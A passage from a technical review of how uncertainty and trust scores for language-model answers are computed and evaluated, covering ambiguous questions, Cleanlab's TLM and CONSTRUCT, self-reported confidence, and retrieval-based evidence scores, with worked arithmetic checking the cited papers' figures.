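| Expert for ambiguous questions | 0.8 (69%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| Mix when â = 0.2 | 1.76 (85%) | −0.70 (33%) |
| Mix when â = 0.7 | 1.16 (76%) | 0.05 (51%) |

In the last cell, for instance, 0.3 × (−1.0) + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.05. A split among the answers lowers the estimated chance of a correct answer from 85% to 33% if the question is probably clear, but only from 76% to 51% if it is probably ambiguous.

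A second version, without separate experts, computes a rejection score, R = −ĉ + λâ, and rejects the answers with the highest R. Training pushes ĉ up for correct answers, although Staliūnaitė and colleagues call it an "error logit", which suggests the opposite. R is therefore high for likely errors, and a positive λ makes the system reject ambiguous questions sooner.

### How much the ambiguity estimate helped

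The table gives PRR for Qwen3-14B. "Predicted" means the system used the classifier's estimate, and "true" means it used the dataset's label, which no system would have in practice.

| Dataset and input | Baseline | Experts, predicted | Experts, true | Penalty, predicted | Penalty, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.508 | 0.446 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.562 | 0.537 |
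| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 | 0.761 | 0.671 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| NCQA, semantic entropy | 0.086 | 0.533 | 0.968 | −0.545 | 0.956 |
| NCQA, all six measures | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.967 | 0.534 | 0.973 |

The large gains on AmbigQA and TriviaQA come from adding the ambiguity estimate to a single weak measure. When the baseline already included all six measures, the experts with predicted ambiguity raised PRR on AmbigQA by 0 to 0.037 across the five models, and by 0.001 or less for three of them. On TriviaQA the gains were 0.001 to 0.013. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose the best settings on the same questions they used to report results.

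The near-perfect results on NCQA are weak evidence about uncertainty. Both "yes" and "no" counted as correct on its ambiguous questions, so all five models got all of these right. Qwen3-14B made eight errors on the 100 test questions, all among the 18 clear ones, so the true label alone is enough to identify 82 of the answers as correct. The penalty version can only do well here if λ is negative, so that ambiguous questions are rejected last. With predicted labels and all six measures, PRR on NCQA fell for three of the five models, under both methods.

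Predicted labels also often beat true ones, which is odd. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. That is possible, but the classifier probably picks up other signs of a likely error, such as how hard the question is. For MI on TriviaQA, the baseline PRR was 0.204, true labels left it at 0.196, and predicted labels raised it to 0.568. If knowing which questions are ambiguous doesn't help, a noisy guess at the same thing shouldn't help that much. The paper lists only the uncertainty measures as the classifier's inputs in one passage but proposes including internal representations in another. A fair test would give the baseline everything the classifier gets.

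The TriviaQA labels could also be part of the problem, and "true" may be too strong a word for them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say that about 16% of the dataset is ambiguous, but their accuracy figures for clear, ambiguous and all questions are consistent only if nearly half of the test questions were labelled ambiguous.

### Models that pick one reading

All of this assumes that ambiguity makes a model look uncertain, but *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models can choose one reading and answer confidently.

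Its dataset has 539 sets of three related questions, written by GPT-5 and checked by human annotators. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another asks for any one of several right answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out something essential. In an example from the instructions to GPT-5, a question about the first football club to win three named European tournaments is changed to say "those tournaments" instead of their names. The annotators made sure that no reading of the third question was clearly more likely than the others.

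Five models answered the questions, and the study computed 16 measures of uncertainty for each answer. On average, all 16 did worse when the test included more than clear questions with one answer. The PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429 on questions with several right answers, and to 0.444 on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions. The same decline appeared in a smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

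The two declines have different causes. When a question has several right answers, a model that has learned them divides its probability among them. With N equally likely answers, each gets 1/N, and a measure based on the answer's probability gives an uncertainty of ln N. For the two factions that is 0.69 nats, even if the model has learned both perfectly. In such cases, the measures overstate the uncertainty of correct answers.

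The uncertainty measures were too low on ambiguous questions, even lower than on clear questions the models got wrong. The models asked for clarification only 0% to 3.5% of the time. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it told them to give only a short answer. In the experiment that removed the subject from factual questions, models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time.

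### Which answers count as correct

The two studies disagree mostly because they label the same behaviour differently. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept an answer that fits any valid reading. *Why Don't You Know?* counts every definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it happens to fit one. Suppose a model sees the question about the most common rock in the Earth's crust:

| Sampled answers | If any valid reading counts | If only asking back counts |
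|---|---|---|
| All say "granite" | Low uncertainty, correct answer | Low uncertainty, wrong answer: a missed error |
| Half say "granite", half "mafic rocks" | High uncertainty, correct answer: a false alarm | High uncertainty, wrong answer: a useful warning |

No change to the uncertainty measure can satisfy both rules. The first requires the score to ignore disagreement between valid readings, while the second requires it to be low for every definite answer to an ambiguous question, even when the samples agree.

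The stricter rule can also change what a test measures. GPT-4.1 got 28 of the 539 clear questions wrong. It never asked for clarification on the ambiguous ones, so all 539 of its answers to them counted as errors, making up 95% of its 567 errors in the mixed test. In that test, PRR mainly reflects how well a measure detects ambiguity. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 on the clear questions and 0.305 on the mix. It separated correct from incorrect answers well when the questions were clear, but didn't fall enough when they were ambiguous.

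The measurements are easier to reconcile. *Why Don't You Know?* compares ambiguous questions with clear questions that the model got wrong, where uncertainty should be highest, so it doesn't show that ambiguous questions produce less uncertainty than clear questions in general. On AmbigQA, ambiguous questions produced slightly more uncertainty for most of the models, but the difference is tiny, with AUROCs close to 0.54. Ambiguity seems to have little effect on these measures in either direction unless the question invites several answers. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the dataset of that name, supports this. Its uncertainty measures lost much less accuracy on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on questions with several right answers, and it attributes this to most ambiguous questions still asking for a single answer.

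Neither rule gives the number a user needs. Suppose half the people who ask about rocks mean the continental crust and half mean the oceanic crust, and the model always says "granite". The first rule gives the model an accuracy of 100% and the second 0%, but half the users get the answer they were looking for, so a calibrated trust score would be 0.5. To estimate that score, a system needs data on how often users intend each reading, which none of these datasets include.

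### Asking back instead of showing a low score

A trust score of 0.5 does little to help the user in that example decide what to do. A clarifying question can split the ambiguous question into two that the model can answer well. Clarifying takes the user some time, however, so the system needs a fast and accurate way to decide when to ask.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for medical questions in *Mind the Ambiguity*. They took clear questions from three medical datasets and had a language model make each one vague by removing clinical details, using less specific words or adding mild contradictions. They used 960 questions to train a linear classifier that detects ambiguity from the answering model's internal state just before it starts its answer. If the estimated probability of ambiguity exceeds 0.5, the system asks for more details.

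In one example, a user asks what to put on a red, itchy rash. The detector gives a score of 0.82, so the system asks for details such as the patient's age and any recent exposures. The user says the rash appeared after they tried a new scented lotion. The score falls to 0.39 and the model answers.

Across four models and three test sets, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to almost 1, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy on the same task. The detector took 1.05 to 1.22 seconds per question, while two methods that sample several answers took about 10 to 35 seconds. Accuracy on vague questions also rose by an average of 9.48 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.8 points for one model and dataset to 17.5 for another.

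The medical detector will probably do less well in practice. A language model rewrote all the vague questions in its main tests, so the classifier may have learned to recognise signs of rewriting, such as less specific vocabulary, rather than ambiguity itself. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise the same concern about an earlier detector that compared original questions with reworded ones. This problem would help explain why the medical detector does so much better than the 0.73 that internal representations reached on AmbigQA, where real users wrote both the ambiguous and the clear questions.

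Liu and colleagues also simulated the clarification. Whenever the detector flagged a vague question, they replaced it with the original clear one, as if the user had supplied every missing detail. Real patients may not know those details. They also measured accuracy only on vague questions, so false alarms did not lower the score. A program that always asked for clarification would have obtained at least as many of the missing details. To see why false alarms matter, suppose that 10 of 100 questions are ambiguous, and that a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 9 of the 90 clear ones. Half of its clarifying questions are then unnecessary.

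The probabilities need checking before anyone uses them to set a threshold. On the medical dataset that Liu and colleagues kept out of training, the detector's ECE was between 0.18 and 0.25 despite a high AUROC.

The detector can't work with a provider that returns only text. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) instead infers ambiguity from several sampled answers, using a small classifier built from six examples. The classifier was right up to 70.8% of the time, whereas earlier prompt-based attempts had mostly done no better than guessing. Sampling adds the delay that the medical detector avoids.

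A system that detects ambiguity still has to work out what to ask. In the medical example it could request a standard list of clinical details, but a general chatbot has to find the word or missing fact that causes the ambiguity. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) points out that AmbigQA can't be used directly to test this, because it gives the possible readings without marking the words that create them.

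A clear question also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the medical tests, clarification raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset from 48.6% to 59.4%, so about 41% of its answers were still wrong. A system that asks good clarifying questions still needs a trust score for the answers it gives afterwards.

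## Scoring every answer by self-checks and repeated sampling: Cleanlab's system

The software company Cleanlab built a general-purpose tool for scoring answers, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM sends extra requests to an existing language model, such as GPT-4.1-mini, and turns the replies into a number from 0 to 1. It can work from text alone, so it can score answers from models whose providers hide token probabilities. Customers don't have to label errors to use it.

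### How TLM builds a score

With its default settings, Cleanlab's TLM combines a self-check with repeated sampling. For the self-check, TLM gives the model the question and the proposed answer and has it assess whether the answer is correct. TLM also has the model answer the same question eight more times and measures how strongly the results contradict each other. An entailment model makes this comparison by default, and an option that needs less computation compares only characters and words. If TLM generated the original answer, it can also use the token probabilities.

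The method dates from a 2024 paper by Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller, who called it BSDetector. Their version combined the same two parts, agreement with sampled answers and a self-check, in a fixed weighted average. Cleanlab's documentation of the current settings describes more components and options but gives no weights.

Unlike semantic entropy, this comparison can give different scores to different answers to the same question. In the Billy Wilder example, where the sampled answers split seven to three, a simple agreement score would give "Poland" 0.7 and "Austria" 0.3.

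(Cleanlab's documentation links disagreement between samples to epistemic uncertainty about vague prompts, and self-checks to aleatoric uncertainty about hard ones. The usual terminology is the other way round.)

Sampling takes time and compute, but customers can reduce it. The "medium" preset takes eight samples and "low" takes four. The fastest preset, "base", takes none and relies only on a self-check. For applications that need a fast response, Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* recommends the base preset, or the low one with a small model. An application can also reduce the wait by showing the answer immediately and adding the score when it is ready.

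### Reading the number

Cleanlab typically treats scores below 0.7 as low and scores above 0.9 as high, but it advises customers to adjust these thresholds to their own use. Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives three examples from an imaginary shop whose chatbot answers questions using a written customer-service policy.

| Customer's question | The chatbot's answer | Trust score | Score on a second run |
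|---|---|---|---|
| Free shipping | Matches the policy | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Returns | Promises 90 days, but the policy allows 30 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Warranties | Admits that the policy has no details, but says most products have a warranty | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The scores change between runs because they depend on several model calls whose outputs vary randomly. Small differences between scores also mean little. In Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* tutorial, "The sum of 1 and 1 is 2" scores 0.960 and "The sum of 1 and 2 is 3" scores 0.984, though both are correct. Cleanlab also warns customers not to compare the size of scores from different presets, since only the ranking of answers carries over between them. A threshold chosen with one preset may therefore be wrong for another.

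According to Cleanlab's own comparison, TLM detects wrong RAG answers with three times the precision of groundedness scores such as those from RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, so it can triple only if the groundedness scores' precision was at most one third. Precision also depends on the threshold for flagging an answer and on how many answers are wrong to begin with. Cleanlab argues correctly, though, that a groundedness score can't detect an answer that repeats the retrieved text faithfully but doesn't address the question.

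### Ownership and availability

Handshake, a recruitment platform that now also supplies training data to AI companies, bought Cleanlab in January 2026. Temkin (2026), in *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*, reports that Handshake mainly wanted Cleanlab's staff. In *Letter from the CEO*, which announced the sale, Cleanlab's chief executive Northcutt (2026) wrote that the team's "singular focus" would be research on data for training frontier models. The letter doesn't mention the future of the hosted scoring service. Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* product page still offered the service after the sale, but that doesn't show how actively anyone maintains it.

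A month before the sale, Cleanlab released the code of its *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025) under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, so customers no longer depend entirely on the hosted service.

### Scoring an output field by field

Companies often use language models to turn documents into database entries, for example by filling in the vendor, date and amount from an invoice. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes a method called CONSTRUCT that scores the whole output and each field. Reviewers can use the field scores to see where an error may be, which they couldn't do with only an overall score.

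CONSTRUCT takes no further samples of the output. It makes five calls to a checking model, which can differ from the model that filled in the fields:

| Call | Task of the checking model | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argue that the output might be wrong, then rate it from 0 to 100 | Whole output |
| 2 | Rate each field from 0 to 100 | Both |
| 3 | Give each field one of five labels, from "certain" (1) to "likely incorrect" (0) | Both |
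| 4 | List the faulty fields, then rate the whole output from 0 to 100 | Both |
| 5 | Weigh the evidence for each field, list the faulty ones, then rate the whole output from 0 to 10 | Both |

A field's score is the average of its results from calls 2 to 5. In calls 4 and 5, a field gets 0.1 if it is on the list of faulty fields and 0.9 if it isn't. One test sentence was "Crestview could sell its stake in us to one or more third parties". GPT-4.1-mini left the company field empty and entered "us" as a location. The company field scored (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.05 and the location field 0.19. The other five fields, which were correctly empty, each scored (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95.

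When all five calls succeed, no field can score below 0.05 or above 0.95. A score of 0.95 means that none of the four checks found anything wrong with the field. Goh and Mueller say that they aim to detect errors, not to produce calibrated probabilities. (Their introductory example has field scores of 0.99 and 0.03, which the formula can't produce from a full set of calls. CONSTRUCT does ignore calls that take too long, so some may have been missing.)

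The score for the whole output is an average of five numbers. Three are the overall ratings from calls 1, 4 and 5. The other two are harmonic means of the field ratings from calls 2 and 3:

harmonic mean = n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

Here n is the number of fields and each S is one field's rating. The harmonic mean gives more weight to low ratings, which makes sense because one wrong field makes the whole output wrong. If six of seven fields are rated 1 and the last is rated 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.87 but the harmonic mean is 7 / 16 = 0.44. The effect weakens as outputs get longer, so with 55 fields rated 1 and one rated 0.1, the harmonic mean is still 0.86. A rating of 0 would require dividing by zero, and the natural fix is to set the mean to 0.

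### The structured-output benchmark

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four datasets. Two contain financial news and messages with personal details. Goh and Mueller wrote the other two, which contain insurance claims and data tables. GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in the fields. GPT-4.1-mini did all the checking. The table shows the range across the five models.

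| Dataset | Fields correct | Outputs with every field correct |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 88.7–94.9% | 42.2–70.0% |
| Personal details | 96.6–97.9% | 26–46% |
| Insurance claims | 75.0–77.5% | 30–40% |
| Data tables | 82.9–96.4% | 28–77% |

A small error rate per field adds up. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the 56 personal-detail fields right, but only 46% of its outputs had no errors. If errors occurred independently, only about 30% of outputs would have none, so the errors must cluster in some documents.

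For whole outputs, CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC than both the average token probability, where the provider supplied it, and a single rating by GPT-4.1-mini acting as a judge. This held on every dataset and with every model. For individual fields, CONSTRUCT outperformed a judge that rated all the fields in one call and another that used a separate call for each field. The paper shows the AUROCs only in charts. *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025), the company's earlier account of the same benchmark, reports 25% better precision and recall.

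The number of calls seems well chosen. Removing any one of the five lowered the AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7% of its value, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to between 0.75 and 0.77. Adding more calls raised the AUROC by less than 1%.

CONSTRUCT's cost is also easier to control, because it makes five calls however many fields there are, while a judge that checks each field separately needs 56 for the personal details. The five calls run at the same time, so the delay is roughly that of the slowest one, up to the time limit. Goh and Mueller don't report the delay in seconds.

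The advantage may be smaller than it looks. The judge's prompt listed helpfulness, depth and creativity as criteria alongside accuracy, though those first three matter little when copying an invoice number. CONSTRUCT's prompts specified strict checks of correctness, so some of the gap may come from better instructions rather than from combining five calls. The benchmark also didn't include a comparison with sampled agreement, so it doesn't show whether TLM's usual eight samples would have helped.

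The reference answers are a second concern. Older datasets had serious mistakes, such as labelling the date of an exam as a date of birth, so Goh and Mueller (2025) were right to clean them. But *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* reports that they found the errors using Cleanlab's own software, along with frontier models. If this software and the trust score tend to detect the same mistakes, the cleaned labels will favour the trust score.

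Some of the datasets also appear to be small. The percentages for insurance claims are all consistent with a set of 30 documents. If so, GPT-5 got nine outputs completely right, and moving one of them from above all the wrong outputs to below them would lower the AUROC by one ninth, or about 0.11.

Goh and Mueller's own benchmark doesn't support their claim that scores like these let companies review 1% to 5% of cases by hand and reliably automate the rest. Even in the best result, 77% accuracy on data tables, 23 of every 100 outputs contained an error. If a reviewer used a perfect score to pick out five of the wrong outputs, 18 of the remaining 95 would still be wrong. Companies may have easier documents, but they need to measure their own error rate before deciding how many to review.

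Extraction also suits self-checks, because the checking model is given the source document. GPT-4.1-mini can catch a wrong date in GPT-5's output by comparing it with the invoice, but it has no document to compare against when it checks a fact from memory.

### Testing the ingredients separately

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared the main ingredients on questions that models answer from memory. They gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, excluded one with a disputed answer, and calculated four scores for each reply:

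- the confidence that the model stated along with its answer
- the probability that the answer was correct, which the model gave in a second call
- the share of three further answers that matched the first
- the average of the stated confidence and the agreement

| Score | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
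| Second-call check | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |
| Average | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.926 | 0.075 |

Stated confidence needs no extra calls, yet it separated right from wrong answers far better than agreement did, and it was reasonably calibrated for both models. The second-call check was slightly better than stated confidence at ranking Sonnet's answers, but it scored DeepSeek's too low, giving them an average of 0.776 when 90.9% were correct. Adding agreement to stated confidence seemed to help with DeepSeek and hurt with Sonnet, but neither change is statistically reliable.

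These results are encouraging for recent models, but the questions were easy for them. DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight, so one more or one fewer could shift the AUROC noticeably. Sonnet 5 isn't Anthropic's strongest model, and a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be on harder or more specialised questions. The experiment also doesn't test TLM directly, since TLM by default takes more samples and compares their meaning.

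Labeling mistakes also affected the results. An automatic comparison with the reference answers gave accuracies of 86% and 88%. Meyer and colleagues then checked every answer marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the reference answer was that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. A confident, correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so correcting these labels made the models look better calibrated. Meyer and colleagues didn't describe a similar check of the answers marked correct, and any mistakes among those would make the models look better than they are.

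### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement did poorly largely because models repeated their mistakes. All three further answers agreed with the wrong one in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The repeated mistakes included false claims about a boxer and about the origin of ambulances.

These repeated errors limit the AUROC that agreement can reach. A wrong answer with full agreement has a score of 1, so a correct answer can only tie with it, and a tie counts as one half. For DeepSeek, even if the other five errors ranked below every correct answer, the AUROC could be no higher than

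(5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.778

The measured value was 0.765, almost at the limit. For Sonnet, the measured value was 0.790 against a limit of 0.875, so something else must have lowered it. One possible cause is that the matching rule missed correct answers with different wording.

More samples help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it is unsure but happens to give the same answer three times, a fourth or eighth sample may differ, but if it has learned a falsehood, all eight will repeat it. Semantic entropy has the same limitation. Combining agreement with another score can then let a wrong answer through. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.6, and all the samples agree, for an agreement score of 1. The average is 0.8, so a system that flags answers below 0.7 would catch this one on stated confidence alone but accept it once agreement is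 included.

A self-check is more likely to catch such an error, because recognising a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. But if the same model does the checking, it relies on the same knowledge. In one of Cleanlab's examples, TLM gave a score of 0.41 to an ISBN for R.F. Kuang's *Katabasis*. The low score may well be justified, but the explanation given was that *Katabasis* didn't appear to be a known book by Kuang, who published the novel in 2025. TLM can use a different model for checking, which might not make the same error, although models trained on similar text may well have learned the same falsehoods.

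### Sensitivity to the prompt

The wording of the prompt affects the confidence score. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and rescored it with two other prompts. One asked for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The new scores differed from those of the original second-call check by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and the prompt.

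That is enough to affect decisions. With a threshold of 0.8, between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers crossed it, although the questions and answers had not changed. Neither alternative was consistently better. Rewording the prompt raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. A developer who changes the confidence prompt, or the model behind it, should therefore choose the threshold again.

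CONSTRUCT uses five different prompts, which may make its average less dependent on any one of them. Goh and Mueller didn't test how much rewording all five would change the scores.

### Scoring single claims in longer answers

A biography can contain four true statements and a false one, so a single score for the whole text is of little use to the reader. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people and a confidence score for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with the person's Wikipedia article without seeing the confidence scores.

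Of the 100 claims, Wikipedia supported 83 and contradicted five, and the article didn't contain enough information to judge the other 12. The average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, so the false claims tended to rank lower. But their average confidence was still high enough to pass a threshold of 0.8, and one of the five scored at least 0.9. Five false claims are too few to be sure, but a threshold that works for short answers may not work for claims in longer texts.

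Checking claims automatically is also hard. Sonnet originally marked 20 claims as contradicted, but a manual check found that 15 of them were correct or undecidable. Without the check, the experiment would have counted those 15 as errors.

Structured outputs are easier to score part by part than free text, because the fields are already separate and each has an expected type of content. In free text, someone has to decide what counts as one claim. "She won the prize in 1998 for her second novel" could be one claim or three. If the year is wrong, the whole sentence is wrong when scored as one claim, but only one part is wrong when it is scored as three.

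### Other signals a developer could use

A system can reword the question slightly instead of repeating it, and lower the score if the answer changes. This can reveal answers that depend on the exact phrasing, which repeated sampling of one prompt would miss. It doesn't solve the problem of learned falsehoods, which a model can repeat however the question is worded.

A classifier that reads the model's internal state, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained, has a better chance of catching wrong answers that the model gives every time. It learns from labels marking which answers were wrong, so it can in principle find a pattern in these errors even when the model is confident. But it needs those labels and access to the model's internals, and TLM was designed to work without either. The classifier may also need retraining for a new version of the model.

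Another possible signal is how typical an answer is of the text a model was trained on. Cleanlab lists an unusual question or answer as one reason for a low trust score. This is a sensible warning, since models have had less opportunity to learn about unusual material. But a typical answer can still be false if it repeats a widespread misconception, and a correct answer about an obscure person may be atypical for any model, even an expert one.

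## Judging whether the retrieved text answers the question

A RAG system has to find its documents, whereas CONSTRUCT already has the right one when it checks an invoice. Retrieved text can be on topic without containing the answer, as the NBA question showed, so many systems score it before the model writes anything.

### A bank's evidence score

*Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search* (Rayyan, Abdelmonem and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system built on 555 documents in Arabic and English from the National Bank of Egypt's website. The system first classifies what kind of service the question is about (the intent), then searches by meaning and by keyword. A reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together, reorders the results and keeps the best five. Six signals make up the core of the score. The example values below are invented.

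| Signal | Weight | Example value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the intent | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Score of the top passage | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Average score of the top five | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| Category consistency | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| Score agreement | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Source diversity | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| **Core** | **1.00** | | **0.780** |

The final score gives the core a weight of 0.75 and a separate keyword score a weight of 0.25. If the keyword score is 0.60, the result is about 0.74:

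0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.735

If the system is very confident about the intent but the pages' labels point to a different service, it multiplies the core by 0.55. The result is then about 0.47:

0.75 × (0.55 × 0.78) + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.472

The system declines to answer when the final score is below 0.42, so in this example the reduction alone wouldn't stop it from answering. A real disagreement would probably lower category consistency too, and if that signal fell from 1 to 0, the final score would be 0.39. A separate rule blocks the answer if the top page belongs to the wrong group of products.

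Rayyan and colleagues state that their score is "not a calibrated probability of answer correctness", so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean a 74% chance that the answer is correct. The weights appear to be design choices rather than estimates from labelled answers. None of the six signals checks whether the retrieved text contains the answer. For a question about a travel card's annual fee, the system could retrieve the card's page and produce high values for most signals even if the page doesn't mention the fee. The full system includes a language model that judges whether the text is sufficient, but it was inactive in the main test.

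That test used 220 questions, all paraphrases of 22 questions that had also informed some of the system's rules. For the 210 questions with a known target page, the system ranked that page first 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a simpler search. The results are less encouraging for the score. The system judged 214 of the 220 questions answerable, but the target page was missing from the top five results for 39 of the 210. Since the system refused only six questions, it accepted at least 33 without the target page in its top five results. Another page may have answered some of these questions, but Rayyan and colleagues didn't check this or whether the six refusals were right.

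In a smaller test of 26 cases, the system also wrote answers. It declined the four questions it was meant to decline and answered the other 22. The same model that wrote the answers judged 16 of them fully supported by the retrieved text. Neither test compared the scores with the correctness of the answers, so there is no evidence that answers scored 0.74 are right more often than those scored 0.47.

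### What a high search score predicts

Passage scores account for at least 40% of the bank system's core. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested how well such scores show that a search has succeeded, using 11 search methods and 28 datasets. On questions that require logical reasoning, the top score was close to useless for predicting whether the first 25 results included a relevant one, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.61.

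The gap between the first score and the 25th was a better measure of confidence than the top score alone. A relevant passage tends to score well above the rest, while a failed search often returns many passages with similar scores. When a system answered only the 10% of reasoning questions with the highest confidence, its accuracy was 65.8% using the top score and 74.1% using the gap, compared with 63.5% when it answered every question.

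Questions about bank products are usually simpler, and on datasets that mainly require matching by meaning, the top score reached an AUROC of about 0.75 with the best methods. But finding a relevant page doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On questions people had typed into Google, Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.23 between the top score and answer quality.

Rayyan and colleagues don't define the bank system's "score agreement" signal, but if it gives a higher value when passages have similar scores, these results also suggest that it may be rewarding failed searches.

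### AB-RAG

Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, made that mistake and then corrected it. The first version lowered an answer's confidence when the passage scores were spread out. Tested alone, this signal had an AUROC of 0.427, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Reversing its sign raised the AUROC to 0.573. The final formula is:

confidence = 0.7 × model certainty + 0.05 × similarity of answer and passages + 0.25 × variance of passage scores

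For models that return only text, certainty is the share of three sampled answers that match the most common one. If confidence is below 0.6, the system fetches five more passages and tries again, for up to three rounds.

Kamthan tested this on 200 trivia questions with Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Of the 139 high-confidence answers, 57.6% matched the reference answer exactly. None of the 61 low-confidence answers did, so a system could have withheld them all without losing any answer that the test counted as correct. But 59 high-confidence answers also failed to match, so a high-confidence rating did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

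Some of those 59 answers were probably right, because exact matching rejects "Wichita, Kansas" if the reference answer is "Wichita". Exact matching may also have made the separation look cleaner than it was. Long answers are more likely to fail an exact match, and they are also more likely to vary in wording, which could lower the agreement between samples. The separation was less clean for Llama 3.2 3B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. There, 51.6% of high-confidence answers matched, compared with 22.2% of low-confidence ones.

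The retrieved text had little to do with the result for Claude Haiku. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so the last term can add only about 0.06, and the similarity term can add at most 0.05. If two of the three samples agree, the confidence can't exceed 0.47 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.58. By this formula, an answer has high confidence only if all three samples agree. (One of the paper's examples has a confidence of 0.83, but the formula allows no more than 0.81, so some of the runs may have used other weights.)

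Adding the retrieval signals seems to have made the score less accurate. Model certainty alone had an AUROC of 0.776 on the trivia questions, compared with 0.733 for the full score. The similarity between the answer and the passages had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Kamthan attributes this to comparing answers of a few words with long passages.

### AttnComp

*AttnComp*, by contrast, bases its score entirely on the retrieved text. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives different weights to different parts of its input. Luo, Cao and Luo (2025) place a short instruction before the retrieved documents and measure how much attention goes from the question to each part. They trained the system on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA, a quarter of them with only irrelevant documents, so that attention shifts to the instruction when no document is relevant.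 The score is 1 minus the instruction's share of attention, so an instruction that receives 30% gives a score of 0.7.

Luo and colleagues sorted answers to other HotpotQA questions into ten bands by score. They measured quality with a word-overlap F1, which is 1 if the answer and the reference have the same words and 0 if they share none. The average F1 was 0.13 for answers scoring below 0.1 and 0.91 for those scoring above 0.9. But across individual answers, the correlation between score and F1 was only 0.35.

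The two results are compatible because band averages hide the differences between individual answers. Suppose half of all answers are right and the score is perfectly calibrated. The correlation between score and correctness is then the standard deviation of the scores divided by 0.5. If most scores are near the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.175, the correlation is 0.175 / 0.5 = 0.35, so a correlation this low doesn't rule out good calibration. But very high and very low scores would be uncommon in this example, and a score near 0.5 is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

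The score also does not account for what the model already knows. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it can mislead when something other than document quality determines the answer.

### Giving relevance scores to the model

In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) put relevance scores into the prompt so that the model can express uncertainty. Their system, CERTA, converts the question, the retrieved text and the answer into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). It then calculates the similarity between each pair of embeddings.

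They tested three versions with GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 on 30 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a relevant text, an incomplete one and an irrelevant one, which makes 180 runs per version. (The paper gives the total as 240, but 90 pairs of question and text and two models make 180.)

| Version | What the prompt adds | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | Nothing | 106 (59%) |
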